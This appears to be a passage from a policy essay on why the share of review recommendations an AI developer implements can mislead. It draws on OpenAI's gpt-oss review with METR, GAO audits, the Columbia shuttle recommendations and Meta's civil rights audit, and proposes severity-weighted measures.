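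A reviewer wanted OpenAI to apply best-of-N scaffolding broadly in its tests. This is software around the model that lets the system generate several options and pick the best. OpenAI replied that it had already run some of these experiments and expected little gain from repeating every test this way.

Its results give this some support. When the model chose the best of several possible next steps in hacking exercises, its scores rose only slightly. None of the extra methods Wallace and colleagues tried on those exercises added more than four percentage points. On the tacit-knowledge test, taking the most common of several answers did not help.

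Neither experiment covered ProtocolQA or TroubleshootingBench, where all the models scored below the experts and a better method could have made the most difference. Wallace and colleagues also listed best-of-N with a language model as judge among the methods that might have improved performance. OpenAI had a fair reason to give the work low priority, but its evidence did not establish whether a better method would have improved performance.

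The same idea also appears in OpenAI's implemented list as "Best of K", limited to cybersecurity. The reviewers may have made two requests, one for cybersecurity and one for all the tests. Or OpenAI may have split a single request into the part it did and the part it refused, which would count one partly implemented recommendation as one success and one refusal.

A reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds, arguing that it covered real troubleshooting too imperfectly to help determine whether a model was High. OpenAI answered that ProtocolQA provided a unique signal, that removing it would leave a major gap, and that wider changes to the criteria were outside the scope of this release.

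This advice conflicted with METR's, because it made little sense to improve ProtocolQA, as METR wanted, and then ignore it in the rating. OpenAI could not satisfy both reviewers, so even a developer that took every recommendation seriously could hardly have implemented 100% of them.

OpenAI also had an interest in keeping ProtocolQA. METR points out that it was the only one of the four biology tests then in use on which o3 had not beaten the expert scores. Without it, o3 and similar models would have looked closer to High. The refusal was still reasonable, because a flawed test of an important skill is usually better than no test, and OpenAI added TroubleshootingBench to address the weakness. All the models scored below the experts on that test too, so ProtocolQA was no longer the only test supporting a rating below High. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model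 designed for life-science research, still has sections on both tests.

An attacker could put questions to a stronger closed model, which runs only on its developer's servers, and use an open model for any it refuses. A reviewer asked OpenAI to calculate how well the two would perform together. OpenAI declined because closed models already answered nearly all the test questions. Most of these questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, so they triggered few refusals.

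OpenAI named one exception, a set of questions about creating biological threats that it had developed with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The original gpt-oss scored zero on these because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the approximate expert score of 20%. OpenAI's reason for not calculating the combined score was good for most of the tests but not for this one. This was the one test where the combined score could have shown something new, and OpenAI could have calculated it without repeating the others.

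None of the three refusals looks like an attempt to avoid a serious safety problem. Keeping ProtocolQA was probably the right decision, and OpenAI's reasons for the other two refusals were reasonable but incomplete. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing its reasons, because all three refusals would have looked equally bad if it had published only the figure of 9 out of 12.

### Why the high-urgency share looks better

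OpenAI implemented 50% of all the recommendations and 75% of the most important ones. The increase is even larger for METR's recommendations, from 47% of all of them to 83% of those with high urgency.

This partly reflects good priorities, since OpenAI had limited time before the release and it made sense to start with the advice reviewers considered most urgent. But "high urgency" is not quite a severity rating. Neither OpenAI nor METR defines the term, and reviewers might call a small correction urgent because it has to happen before publication.

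The high-urgency share also counts the request for criteria as fully implemented. Using METR's label for that item would lower OpenAI's figure from 9 of 12 to 8 of 12, or 67%. Even the lower figure gives the missing criteria the same weight as a missing graph, and weighting by urgency alone would not fix this.

The high-urgency share also leaves out the eight lower-urgency items that OpenAI neither adopted nor described. They may include some of METR's own lower-urgency items, eight of which its table lists as unimplemented: four additional evaluations, two suggestions about elicitation, one mitigation and one request for information. The two groups of eight may not be the same, because nobody has explained how the reviewers' lists overlapped. If they are mostly the same, about half of the advice that OpenAI passed over without public explanation was to run more tests.

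## What enters the count

OpenAI and METR disagreed about the status of one recommendation on an existing list. Earlier decisions about which recommendations to list, and in what form, can change the implementation share by much more.

Suppose a reviewer working without interference would make 20 recommendations, and the developer is willing to do the work for 8 of them. The implemented share would be 8/20, or 40%. In the steps that follow, the developer never does more work than this.

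### Scope limits

The developer often decides what the reviewer may advise on. In the invented case, the developer asks only for changes it can finish before the release. This excludes 5 of the 20 recommendations, all of them slow projects it would have declined. The share implemented rises from 8/20, or 40%, to 8/15, or 53%.

OpenAI set limits of this kind for gpt-oss. METR reports that, besides the limit of 14 business days, recommendations had to be relevant to catastrophic risk, rely on data that OpenAI could obtain, and concern either elicitation or additional evaluations. These rules would have excluded a six-month laboratory trial with novices, for example. An earlier version of the guidelines also covered mitigations, which reduce a danger instead of measuring it. METR submitted one mitigation, which it rated low priority.

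OpenAI also limited what reviewers could say about topics in scope. It asked METR whether the justifications for its High threshold were clear, but not whether they were valid. It did not ask about attackers with more resources than it had assumed, either. METR's example is a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and then releases the new weights for others to build on.

METR's tally gives a rough idea of how much scope matters. Of its 17 recommendations, 13 fell into the two main categories, elicitation and evaluations. OpenAI implemented 7 of those 13 and 1 of the other 4. If METR had kept strictly to the two main categories, the overall figure would have been 54% instead of 47%, and its request for clear criteria might have been left out.

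The count also depends on when the developer applies the limit. OpenAI cited scope when it declined to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds, but a reviewer had already submitted the recommendation, so it counted as a refusal. If OpenAI had ruled the subject out in advance, it would have implemented 11 of 21 recommendations (52%) instead of 11 of 22 (50%), and its share for high-urgency recommendations would have risen from 75% to 82%.

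A time limit is still reasonable when a company is preparing a release and wants advice it can use. It also makes the refusals more informative, since the reviewers were supposed to submit only work that OpenAI could finish in time. But even if each of the 22 tasks was feasible in 14 business days, it may not have been feasible to finish all of them in that time.

In public audit, the audited organisation has much less control over the subject. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. According to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* for fiscal year 2025, 96% of its audit resources went to subjects that Congress had requested or required. An agency can dispute GAO's recommendations, but it can't limit GAO to problems that the agency could fix in three weeks.

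### Negotiation over the draft

The invented reviewer now has a draft with 15 recommendations, 7 of which the developer doesn't want to carry out. The developer shows that one of the 7 rests on a misunderstanding and argues that two others are impractical. The reviewer drops all three, and the share of recommendations implemented becomes 8/12, or 67%. A reader of the final version sees 12 recommendations and can't tell that the draft had 15.

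England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates risks to patients, published *Recommendations but no action* in 2024 on behalf of a group of national health organisations. The report describes strong agreement that the people who will receive a recommendation should help to develop it. They can tell the reviewer whether they have the power to make the change and which remedies they have already tried. One hospital trust told the group that its own investigators sometimes wrote recommendations in isolation, and that the teams concerned might then be unable to carry them out. An outside reviewer of an AI company could easily make the same mistake, because they may never have seen the company's training systems.

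Reviewers can also weaken their advice without any pressure from the organisation under review. In the United Nations' Universal Periodic Review, governments examine each other's human rights records and make recommendations, and civil society groups suggest recommendations for them to make. In *The Universal Periodic Review*, McMahon (2013) compared the groups' suggestions with the governments' recommendations. Most of the governments' versions were more general, which left the reviewed state freer to decide what counted as compliance.

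Outsiders can judge such changes only if they can see both versions, as they can with METR's paired reviews of Anthropic's reports. They can't make a similar comparison for gpt-oss because OpenAI treats the content of early drafts as confidential. METR's account of the review originally mentioned differences between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version, to help explain how OpenAI had responded to the request for clear criteria. METR removed the reference at OpenAI's request and says that its conclusions did not change.

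Some organisations count only recommendations that both sides have agreed on. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group tracked 72 "agreed recommendations" from 28 evaluations in its 2025 review of progress. The 72 would not include any recommendation that management had rejected at the outset. Under that rule, the invented developer's share would be 8/8, or 100%.

### Splitting and merging

One of the 8 recommendations that the hypothetical developer accepted was to document its tests better. Someone could list this as five recommendations: to record the model version, the number of attempts, the tools available, the scoring rules and the human comparison scores. The list would then grow from 12 to 16 and the number implemented from 8 to 12, so the share implemented would rise from 67% to 75% even though the engineers write the same documentation.

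In general, if a developer has implemented *a* of *n* recommendations and someone divides one of the implemented items into *k* parts, then:

**new share = (a + k − 1) ÷ (n + k − 1)**

Splitting an implemented item adds the same number to the top and bottom of the fraction, which raises any share below 100%. Dividing the documentation request into 20 parts instead of 5 would give 27/31, or 87%. Splitting one of the four refused items into five would lower the share from 67% to 50%. Merging items can be just as misleading. A reviewer who combined all 8 implemented items into one would give the developer 1/5, or 20%.

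Advice has no natural unit, so the count can change even if nobody manipulates the list. In OpenAI's appendix on gpt-oss, the entry on checking ProtocolQA's reliability covers three actions: confirming that the model never refused a question, adding training data, and building a new test. If OpenAI had counted these as three recommendations, its total would have been 13 of 24, or 54%, and it could have said that it had acted on most of the advice. A separate entry covers training data similar to ProtocolQA, so the two entries may partly describe the same work. OpenAI grouped the entries under its own headings and didn't reproduce the reviewers' original text, so it's hard to tell how the reviewers had divided their advice.

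Larger organisations have the same difficulty. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* credits GAO with prompting the State Department to implement over 200 recommendations on its cybersecurity programme. For comparison, GAO made 1,833 new recommendations to the whole federal government in fiscal 2025. Each of the 200 may have fixed a real problem, and listing them separately helps engineers assign and check the work. But GAO also advised the Department of Energy to take a risk-based approach to cleaning up radioactive waste at one site, and GAO estimates this will save about $5 billion. In a simple count, that advice counts about as much as one of the 200 cybersecurity recommendations.

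The number of recommendations can also change sharply even when the amount of auditing barely changes. In fiscal 2026, GAO made 1,173 new recommendations, 36% fewer than the year before, although it issued almost as many products (663, down from 671). The totals alone don't show whether GAO's auditors found fewer problems, studied different subjects or grouped their advice differently.

### Vague wording

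The invented developer still refuses four of the 16 recommendations on its list. One is to monitor every action its AI agents take, starting by the end of March. If the reviewer changes this to "strengthen monitoring of AI agents", the developer can point to a small upgrade it has already made and mark the item as implemented. If the same thing happens with one other refused recommendation, the implemented share is 14/16, or 88%, compared with 40% originally, and the developer has done no additional work.

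The Universal Periodic Review offers an unusually large body of evidence on wording. The reviewed state either accepts a recommendation or merely "notes" it. McMahon, in *Framing the Picture*, analysed almost 80,000 recommendations from the first 33 sessions, using a database kept by UPR Info, an organisation that follows the process. States had accepted about 75% of them. The database sorts recommendations into five categories according to their main verb:

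| Category | What the recommendation asks for | Share of all recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seeking assistance, sharing information, or action by other states | Under 1% |
| 2 | Continuing existing efforts | 16% |
| 3 | Considering a change | 8% |
| 4 | General action, such as "promote" or "strengthen" | 39% |
| 5 | Specific, tangible and verifiable action | 36% |

States accepted 88% of the recommendations in the softer categories (1, 2 and 4), but only 55% of those in categories 3 and 5. A typical set of 100 recommendations, with the actual mix of wording, would produce about 73 acceptances. If reviewers used the softer categories for 80 of the 100 and the acceptance rates stayed the same, the number would rise to about 81.

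The acceptance rates probably wouldn't stay quite the same, because wording doesn't fully explain the gap of 33 percentage points. McMahon points out that recommendations in the less popular categories tend to be more expensive or politically difficult. A state that refuses to abolish the death penalty may be just as unwilling to "take steps towards" abolishing it. Verbs alone also don't easily explain Category 3, because promising to consider something commits a state to very little, yet these requests are among those states accept least often.

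Politics also affects the figures. Western governments are the most active in making recommendations, and theirs tend to fall into the demanding categories, 3 and 5. African and Asian governments mainly ask for continued or general action, and they address most of their recommendations to each other and to their own regions. Some states may reject recommendations as much because of who made them as because of their content. Acceptance also varies with the state under review. The Center for Economic and Social Rights (CESR) recoded a sample of recommendations on economic and social rights and found that Western countries accepted 53%, compared with 80–90% in other regions.

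A recommendation's subject may affect its acceptance even more than its wording does. OpenGlobalRights' *Putting universality into the Universal Periodic Review* reports that recommendations on economic, social and cultural rights had high acceptance in most regions, whatever kind of action they called for. Specific requests can therefore be accepted when governments find the subject less threatening. But the article also warns that vague recommendations let states adopt self-serving plans without having to justify their decisions against any benchmark.

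All these figures measure acceptance, which is only a promise to act. UPR Info's *Beyond promises* (2014) found that states had fully or partly implemented 48% of recommendations about two and a half years after their first reviews. McMahon argues that soft wording also makes it easier to claim compliance. This is plausible, but we can't test it with acceptance rates. We would need to compare what states claimed to have done with what they did, separately for vague and specific recommendations.

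Loose wording may also have contributed to the disagreement between OpenAI and METR over "clear criteria" for rating a model as High. If METR had asked OpenAI to publish, for each test, the score at which a model would count as High, they would have had much less room to disagree. OpenAI might also have refused outright, which would have lowered its count of implemented recommendations but given readers more information.

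### When the reviewer has a target

Reviewers also have reason to want a high share, since it suggests that people find their advice useful. GAO, for example, reports a measure of its own performance based on the percentage of its past recommendations that agencies have implemented. Its target is 80%, and the result for fiscal 2025 was 77%, up from 70% the year before.

GAO changed the measure between those two results. Until 2024, it gave agencies four years to implement a recommendation, and since 2025 it has given them five. GAO said solutions take longer because government problems have become more complex and often involve several agencies. In its historical data, the implementation rate rose by an average of 4 percentage points between the fourth and fifth years, which would have raised 70% to 74%. Only the other 3 points of the increase went beyond what the extra year would be expected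 to add. If GAO counts the years from when it made each recommendation, the two results may describe the same recommendations, measured a year apart.

GAO disclosed the change and kept the 80% target for 2026 and 2027. The longer period is easy to defend if agencies are still working on the advice in the fifth year. But a reader who saw only the two percentages could easily think agencies had become much more responsive.

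A target can also influence what reviewers write. Suppose an audit team with an 80% target drafts ten recommendations. Seven are routine and each has a 90% chance of being implemented in time, while three are ambitious and each has a 30% chance. The expected share implemented in time is 72%. If the team drops two of the ambitious ones, the expected share rises to 82.5%, which is above the target, but the public loses two chances at an important reform.

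GAO's record gives little sign that its auditors have avoided difficult subjects on a large scale to raise the implementation rate. From 2020 to 2025 the rate ranged from 70% to 77%, always below the current target. GAO has other targets that discourage timid advice. It aims for $50 billion a year in financial benefits, such as savings that follow from its work, and reported $62.7 billion in 2025. Auditors who made only easy recommendations could raise the implementation rate, but they would probably find it harder to produce large savings. GAO also wants 60% of its new products to contain recommendations, and doesn't aim for 100% because it recognises that some audits don't call for any.

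The World Bank tried to change what its follow-up system rewarded. Under the old Management Action Record, managers wrote action plans in response to evaluations, and both management and the evaluators rated progress. The Independent Evaluation Group wanted to address the system's shortcomings by focusing more on the outcomes its recommendations were meant to achieve, and a committee of the bank's board endorsed the reform in September 2020. The group's *Management Action Record* describes how the bank replaced the action plans and ratings with qualitative analysis of progress towards those outcomes.

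Managers can complete an action plan without solving the problem. A bank that agrees to make its projects safer might complete two actions, writing a manual and training its staff, and still find accidents as common as before. Dividing the training into five courses would raise the count of completed actions without making the projects safer.

Judging outcomes also has drawbacks, because they take longer to appear and may improve or worsen for reasons unrelated to the recommendation. The bank has since resumed ratings. According to the Independent Evaluation Group's *Post Evaluation Actions*, the evaluators now use management's self-assessment to prepare an annual rating, but they rate progress towards outcomes.

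### The case for targets

Targets could also improve recommendations by making reviewers care whether anyone can follow them. HSSIB's work shows what can happen when reviewers have little reason to care. Hospitals and other providers told its group that they were "swamped" by recommendations, some of which duplicated or contradicted each other. A register of national recommendations on maternity and newborn care alone has 708 entries. Most recommendations in the health system had no cost estimate, few required a formal reply, and most of the organisations that made them didn't check what happened next.

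Providers also felt unable to refuse bad advice, particularly about safety, because refusing could make them look defensive. In those conditions, a low implementation share may be the reviewers' fault. *Why safety recommendations don't (always) work* (Macrae, 2025) likewise lists the sheer number of recommendations and the weak evidence behind some of them among eight common problems. Reviewers who had to report an implementation share would have a good reason to drop duplicates and find out what the work would cost.

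Such a reviewer would also have a reason to write clearly. HSSIB reproduces a checklist from the English health service's patient safety team, under which a recommendation should state who should do what, allow objective evidence of completion, have a definite end point, and be within the recipient's powers. If the work needs new money, the recommendation should go to an organisation that provides funding. A hospital will probably not carry out even an important recommendation if it cannot afford the work.

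A recommendation can set a clear outcome and leave the method to the recipient. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch told HSSIB's group that it produced hundreds of recommendations in the 1980s and 1990s, many of which told organisations quite directly what to do. It now describes the risk and the outcome it wants, and leaves the solution to the recipient, who is often better placed to find one. It also doesn't repeat a rejected recommendation unless it has new evidence. An AI reviewer could similarly ask a developer to ensure that its monitors catch at least 95% of staged sabotage attempts. The engineers could then choose the software, and both sides could check the result.

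Good and bad editing can have the same effect on the share, because removing an impossible request raises it and so does removing an inconvenient one. McMahon found no trend towards softer or harder wording in Universal Periodic Review recommendations over about a dozen years, so reviewers don't inevitably drift towards easy requests. But the governments that write those recommendations have no acceptance target to meet, so this is only weak evidence about what they would do with one.

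On balance, a target for reviewers seems a poor way to get better recommendations. A checklist can encourage clarity and realism without rewarding reviewers for avoiding difficult subjects. A target is also safer for GAO than it would be for AI reviewers. GAO gets its assignments from Congress and makes more than a thousand recommendations a year, so omitting a few hardly affects its result. AI reviewers often depend on the developer for access and may make fewer than 20 recommendations.

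The English health department intends to design a national system for tracking and prioritising safety recommendations, according to its response in HSSIB's *Mental health inpatient settings*. Such a system could help hospitals decide what to do first and show where nobody has acted. If it also ranked reviewers by the percentage of their advice that hospitals followed, the reviewers would have the same incentive as the invented audit team.

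The gpt-oss review shows how strong that incentive could be. METR could have improved its figures by leaving out its request for clear criteria. The share of recommendations implemented would have risen from 8 of 17 to 8 of 16, and the share of high-urgency ones from 5 of 6 to 5 of 5.

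## How a high share can hide refused critical items

Even if nobody trims, splits or softens the list, an implementation share weights every recommendation equally. Simple algebra shows when most of the danger remains despite a high share, and how large the error can be.

### The share and the risk removed

Suppose a reviewer makes *n* recommendations. For each one, let *d* be 1 if the developer implements it and 0 if not. Let *r* be the risk that implementing it would remove, measured for example as the expected harm from the accidents it would prevent. The implementation share *S* is the average of *d*.

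The fraction of the listed risk that the developer has removed, *R*, counts each item in proportion to its risk:

**R = (sum of r × d) ÷ (sum of r)**

Dividing the top and bottom by *n* turns both sums into averages, so R = mean(r × d) ÷ mean(r). The link between *R* and *S* is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Its definition is:

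**cov(r, d) = mean(r × d) − mean(r) × S**

Rearranging this gives mean(r × d) = mean(r) × S + cov(r, d). Dividing by mean(r) then gives the result:

**R = S + cov(r, d) ÷ mean(r)**

If the developer implements dangerous and trivial items at the same rate, the covariance is zero, so the share equals the fraction of risk removed. The share overstates progress exactly when the developer is less likely to implement the riskier items, and understates it when the developer is more likely to implement them.

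For example, suppose a list has 18 items with a risk of 1 each, all implemented, and 2 items with a risk of 20 each, both refused. The share implemented is 18/20, or 90%. The total risk is 18 + 40 = 58, of which the developer has removed 18, or 31%. The formula gives the same result, since the average risk is 2.9 and the covariance is 0.9 − 2.9 × 0.9 = −1.71, so R = 0.90 − 1.71/2.9 = 0.31. A developer that implemented only the 2 high-risk items would have a share of 10% but would have removed 69% of the risk.

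The gap depends on how much more dangerous the refused items are. If each refused item carries *k* times the risk of each implemented one, then R = S ÷ (S + (1 − S) × k). For a share of 90%, this gives:

| Risk of a refused item, compared with an implemented one | Risk removed |
|---|---|
| The same | 90% |
| 3 times | 75% |
| 9 times | 50% |
| 20 times | 31% |
| 100 times | 8% |

In practice nobody can observe *r* directly, which is one reason organisations report *S*. A weighted share is an attempt to approximate *R* with severity ratings. Even a perfect *R* would cover only the risks on the list.

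### Why the refused items may be the serious ones

Serious recommendations often cost more to implement. Rewriting a paragraph of documentation takes an afternoon, but inspecting every action of every AI agent takes computing power and staff. Other serious fixes delay a release or remove a feature that customers pay for.

Serious fixes prevent more harm, so high cost alone doesn't explain why a developer refuses them. Refusing them can save the developer money when much of that harm would fall on other people. Suppose a minor fix costs $50,000 and prevents $1 million of expected harm, while a major one costs $5 million and prevents $20 million. Both are worth making for society. But if the developer would bear only 10% of the harm, the minor fix saves it $100,000 and the major one saves it $2 million, so it makes the minor fix and refuses the major one. With 18 minor fixes and 2 major ones,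 this developer would produce the 90% share and the 31% risk reduction in the example above. If it had to bear more than 25% of the harm, it would make all 20.

Developers usually find and fix some problems before a reviewer arrives, and they have good reason to start with serious problems that are easy to fix. The serious problems that remain are therefore more likely to be hard to fix.

A developer may implement a larger share of the critical recommendations than of the rest, as OpenAI did with the high-urgency ones in the gpt-oss review. Some critical fixes take little work, such as correcting a setting that lets a model under test reach the internet. A regulator or a board can also forbid a release until the developer has dealt with the critical items, which makes refusing them worse for the developer than implementing them. So a high share isn't evidence that the developer has avoided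 the hard work. The share alone doesn't show whether the critical items were refused more or less often than the rest.

### When one open route is enough

*R* has its own weakness, because it depends on the risks adding up. They roughly do when accidents are unrelated. If a system has ten independent faults and each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year is about 9.6%. Repairing nine of the faults lowers it to 1%, so removing 90% of the listed risk makes the system about 90% safer.

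Attackers look for a route that is still open. Suppose thieves could copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, by any of ten equally easy routes. If the developer closes nine, both *S* and *R* are 90%, but the thieves use the tenth. Most of the protection comes only when the developer closes the last route, so the value of each fix depends on which others the developer makes. Closing nine would still help if the tenth were harder to use or easier to watch.

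Where defences are layered, however, a developer can reasonably refuse a recommendation that looks critical if another layer provides the same protection. If harm occurs only when three independent safeguards all fail, and each fails one time in ten, the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000. A developer that refuses to improve the first safeguard but makes the second ten times more reliable still cuts the risk to 1 in 10,000.

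### The Columbia recommendations

The space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and knocked a hole in the heat-resistant panels on the front of the left wing. As Columbia returned, hot air entered through the hole and melted the wing's structure. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) made 29 recommendations and wanted NASA to carry out 15 of them before any shuttle flew again.

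NASA set up an independent group to assess its work on the 15 recommendations. The Return to Flight Task Group's *Executive Summary* (2005) reports that NASA fully met the intent of 12, or 80%. Some of the 12 were fairly simple, such as using digital cameras to photograph finished work and having two people present whenever workers sealed part of the vehicle. Others took serious engineering. For example, NASA redesigned the bolt catchers on the booster rockets after tests showed a safety factor of 0.956, below the specified 1.4.

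The three recommendations that NASA did not fully meet concerned the sequence of events that had destroyed Columbia:

- **Debris.** The external tank could still shed foam or ice large enough to cripple the orbiter, the winged vehicle that carried the crew.
- **Hardening.** NASA had made the orbiter somewhat tougher, but debris from the tank could still critically damage it.
- **Inspection and repair.** NASA could now inspect the heat shield in orbit, but its repair methods were not mature enough to rely on.

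The Return to Flight Task Group treated these recommendations as steps in a single plan for reducing risk. In order, the defences were:

| Defence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Stop the tank from shedding dangerous debris | Not met |
| Make the orbiter able to survive a strike | Not met |
| Find any damage in orbit | Met |
| Repair the damage in orbit | Not met |
| Shelter the crew on the space station until a rescue | Workable, but not one of the 15 |

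The success with inspection was less useful without a reliable repair, because a crew could discover that their shuttle was too damaged to land and have only the space station as a refuge. NASA had added this refuge on its own initiative and planned it for only the first two flights. The count of 15 did not include it.

The record also supports the cost argument. The Return to Flight Task Group's *Assessment of the CAIB Recommendations* dates six of the 12 successes to December 2004 or earlier, and the three failures to the final meeting in June 2005. NASA considered 17 ways of hardening the orbiter and installed four before the flight, mainly because they were mature and fitted the schedule. It dropped a plan for much stronger wing panels because the cost and timetable made little sense for a fleet due to retire by 2010.

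Seven members of the group warned in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005) that the item-by-item verdicts might leave "an impression of accomplishment" without giving a full picture. They argued that NASA should have ranked the CAIB's recommendations alongside the hazards it was already tracking, then spent its money where it would reduce the total risk most. Better cost control might have left funds to fix dangerous hardware that had played no part in the accident. On this view, implementing all 15 recommendations might still have been a poor use of the budget.

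### The case for flying anyway

The Task Group wrote that the three shortfalls did not make the shuttle unsafe, that no spaceflight is free of risk, and that nobody should use its verdicts to calculate the next flight's chance of success. It did not conclude that the shuttle should stay on the ground. The decision whether to fly belonged to NASA, which had formally accepted the remaining risk.

There were good arguments for NASA's decision. Engineers had removed the foam ramp that destroyed Columbia, added heaters to prevent ice, and greatly improved the cameras that would reveal a strike. The debris recommendation was also extremely demanding. NASA was to "initiate an aggressive program" to eliminate all debris from the tank. It had clearly initiated one, but the Task Group took the recommendation to require eliminating all critical debris, which proved impossible.

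The group's technical panel dissented on both debris and hardening. If the panel's view had prevailed, the share would have been 14 out of 15, or 93%, with no change to the shuttle. The group reached its verdict on repair by a slim margin. Harwood (2005), in *Board*, reported that panel members considered the failures partly a matter of semantics, and that the group's chairman, a former shuttle pilot, said he would be willing to fly on the next mission.

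When Discovery launched on 26 July 2005, its tank shed several pieces of foam that NASA considered too large to be safe. Engineers had expected the largest piece to be about the size of a marshmallow and weigh a tenth of a pound, according to *Independent Task Group Stands Down, Members Criticize NASA's Return to Flight Work*. The largest piece came from a long foam ramp that shielded cables and pipes on the hydrogen tank. It missed the orbiter, and the crew landed safely, but NASA grounded the fleet again for nearly a year.

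NASA had known that similar ramps lost foam on two early flights, but it had seen no losses since changing the design, so it replaced only the front 10 feet of this 38-foot ramp. It did not calculate a separate probability for the hydrogen tank's ramp, because it assumed that its analysis of a similar ramp on the oxygen tank covered the risk. An *R* based on NASA's estimates would therefore have given this ramp too little weight. For the sources it did analyse, NASA's estimates of the chance of critical damage to the heat-shield tiles ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, so the risks on a real list can differ by a factor of 100.

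The foam loss showed that the Task Group was right about debris. Whether it was reasonable to fly depended on how likely a strike was and what the crew could do afterwards. Losing foam doesn't prove the decision was unreasonable, since NASA had a plan for rescuing the crew. Nor does the safe landing prove it was reasonable, since the foam might have hit the wing. The count of 12 recommendations met out of 15 didn't measure the likelihood of a strike or the crew's options after one.

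### The White House commitments

A study of AI companies shows a similar gap between an overall score and one important item. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed voluntary commitments on AI at the White House. These differ from recommendations, which a company may never have accepted.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had satisfied them by the end of 2024. The average score was 54%. The average for securing model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it. Someone who steals the weights of a dangerous model can run it without the developer's safeguards, so securing them is among the most serious commitments.

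Model-weight security accounted for 3 of the 30 indicators, so a company could fail all three and still score 90%. Meta and IBM both scored zero on weight security but 67% and 53% overall. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%, but half of them received full marks automatically because they made no models that produced either. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. This fits the cost argument, since companies want customers to know what their products can do.

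The 17% figure probably exaggerates how poorly companies protected their models. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies disclosed, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some signatories largely did not develop models and had few weights worth stealing. Meta published the weights of its leading models for anyone to download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, whose models would have attracted thieves much more, scored highest, at 67%. Weighting each company by the harm a theft could cause would probably have raised the average well above 17%.

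Anthropic was the only company that publicly described a programme for detecting insider threats. OpenAI had the highest overall score, 83%, without meeting that indicator. Strong defences against outside hackers may do nothing to stop an employee who can copy the weights, so this one gap could be enough to allow theft.

### Meta's civil rights audit

Meta's response to an audit of Facebook makes it possible to examine a complete list, including the refusals. Civil rights groups had pressed for the audit, which ran from 2018 to 2020. Meta (2021) published the status of all 117 "recommendations and actions", some of which described work that Facebook had already done. Counting the entries by subject gives this table:

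| Subject | Items | Implemented | In progress or ongoing | Under evaluation | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability structure | 14 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Advertising | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Algorithmic bias | 7 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Content moderation | 32 | 16 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Diversity and inclusion | 21 | 9 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Elections and census | 37 | 31 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 117 | 65 | 42 | 8 | 2 |

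Meta had implemented 56% of the list and declined less than 2%. Both recommendations it declined concerned elections, the subject with by far the highest implementation share, 84%. The auditors had asked Meta to have human reviewers decide whether to remove content that users reported as voter interference, and to let users appeal if a reviewer found no violation.

Meta answered that sending every report to a reviewer could slow down the removal of harmful posts, and that the vast majority of reported posts broke no rules. It preferred to use reviewers for posts its software had detected and to study user reports for trends. This is a reasonable argument about efficiency, but a false notice about one town's polling station may never show up as a trend. Meta had implemented a separate recommendation on very local voter suppression, which probably reduced the harm from refusing these two.

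*Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (Murphy and Cacace, 2020) reported that civil rights groups had named voter and census suppression by domestic political forces as their biggest concern. But the two refused items were not obviously the most important on the list. Meta did implement a recommendation to prohibit posts that called official voting methods or ballots fraudulent, which addressed one of the auditors' main criticisms.

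Some of the more demanding items were still under evaluation, so a reader who looked only for refusals would have missed them. On algorithmic bias, Meta was consulting experts, writing guidelines and piloting a fairness review, but it had not decided whether to make bias checks mandatory across the company or to require training for every team that built algorithms. Engadget's *Meta is still working on changes recommended during last year’s civil rights audit* (2021) noted that the unresolved items included some of the audit's most contentious issues.

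One of the auditors' gravest concerns was Facebook's decision to exempt politicians from fact-checking. None of the 117 recommendations was to end the exemption, so Meta could have implemented 100% of them and still kept it.

*An Update on Meta's Civil Rights Progress* (Austin, 2023) reports that by March 2023 Meta had implemented or was continuing to implement 97 items, had 11 in progress and 3 under evaluation, and had declined six. Meta did not name the six. The four new refusals could have come from the eight items that were under evaluation in 2021, but outsiders can't tell.

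Meta had moved ongoing work into the same category as finished work, so the jump from 65 implemented items to 97 "implemented or ongoing" isn't necessarily rapid progress. The total of implemented, ongoing and in-progress items rose only from 107 to 108. Meta may have finished many items in those 16 months, but the two tallies don't show how many.

Implemented items can also lapse. Meta noted in 2021 that some of its election measures were no longer active, but still counted them as implemented. The recommendation on its Diverse Slate Approach, under which managers were expected to consider candidates from under-represented groups for open positions, is also listed as implemented in the 2021 tally. Meta ended that approach in a January 2025 memo published in Axios' *Read* (2025).

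## Weighting recommendations by severity and by strength of action

The simplest way to keep minor successes from hiding a critical refusal is to calculate a separate implementation share for each severity class. The developer whose 90% overall share hid two dangerous refusals would then report implementing 18 of 18 minor recommendations and 0 of 2 critical ones.

To weight recommendations by severity, the reviewer has to define the ratings and rate every recommendation. METR already does something similar for its disagreements with Anthropic, calling an issue critical if it is likely to change a report's conclusion. A scale for recommendations would describe what could happen if the developer did nothing. A reviewer might call a recommendation critical if the unsolved problem could cause severe harm by itself, major if another safeguard would also have to fail, and minor if it affects only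 how clearly the developer reports its work.

Separate shares still treat all items within a class as equal, and they give readers several figures to interpret. Anyone who wants a single number will need to combine the shares.

### The weighted share

A weighted share gives each recommendation a weight *w*, usually based on its severity, with *d* again 1 for an implemented item and 0 for any other:

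**weighted share = (sum of w × d) ÷ (sum of w)**

If the weights were proportional to risk, this would equal *R*, the fraction of the listed risk removed. In practice, reviewers have to guess the weights.

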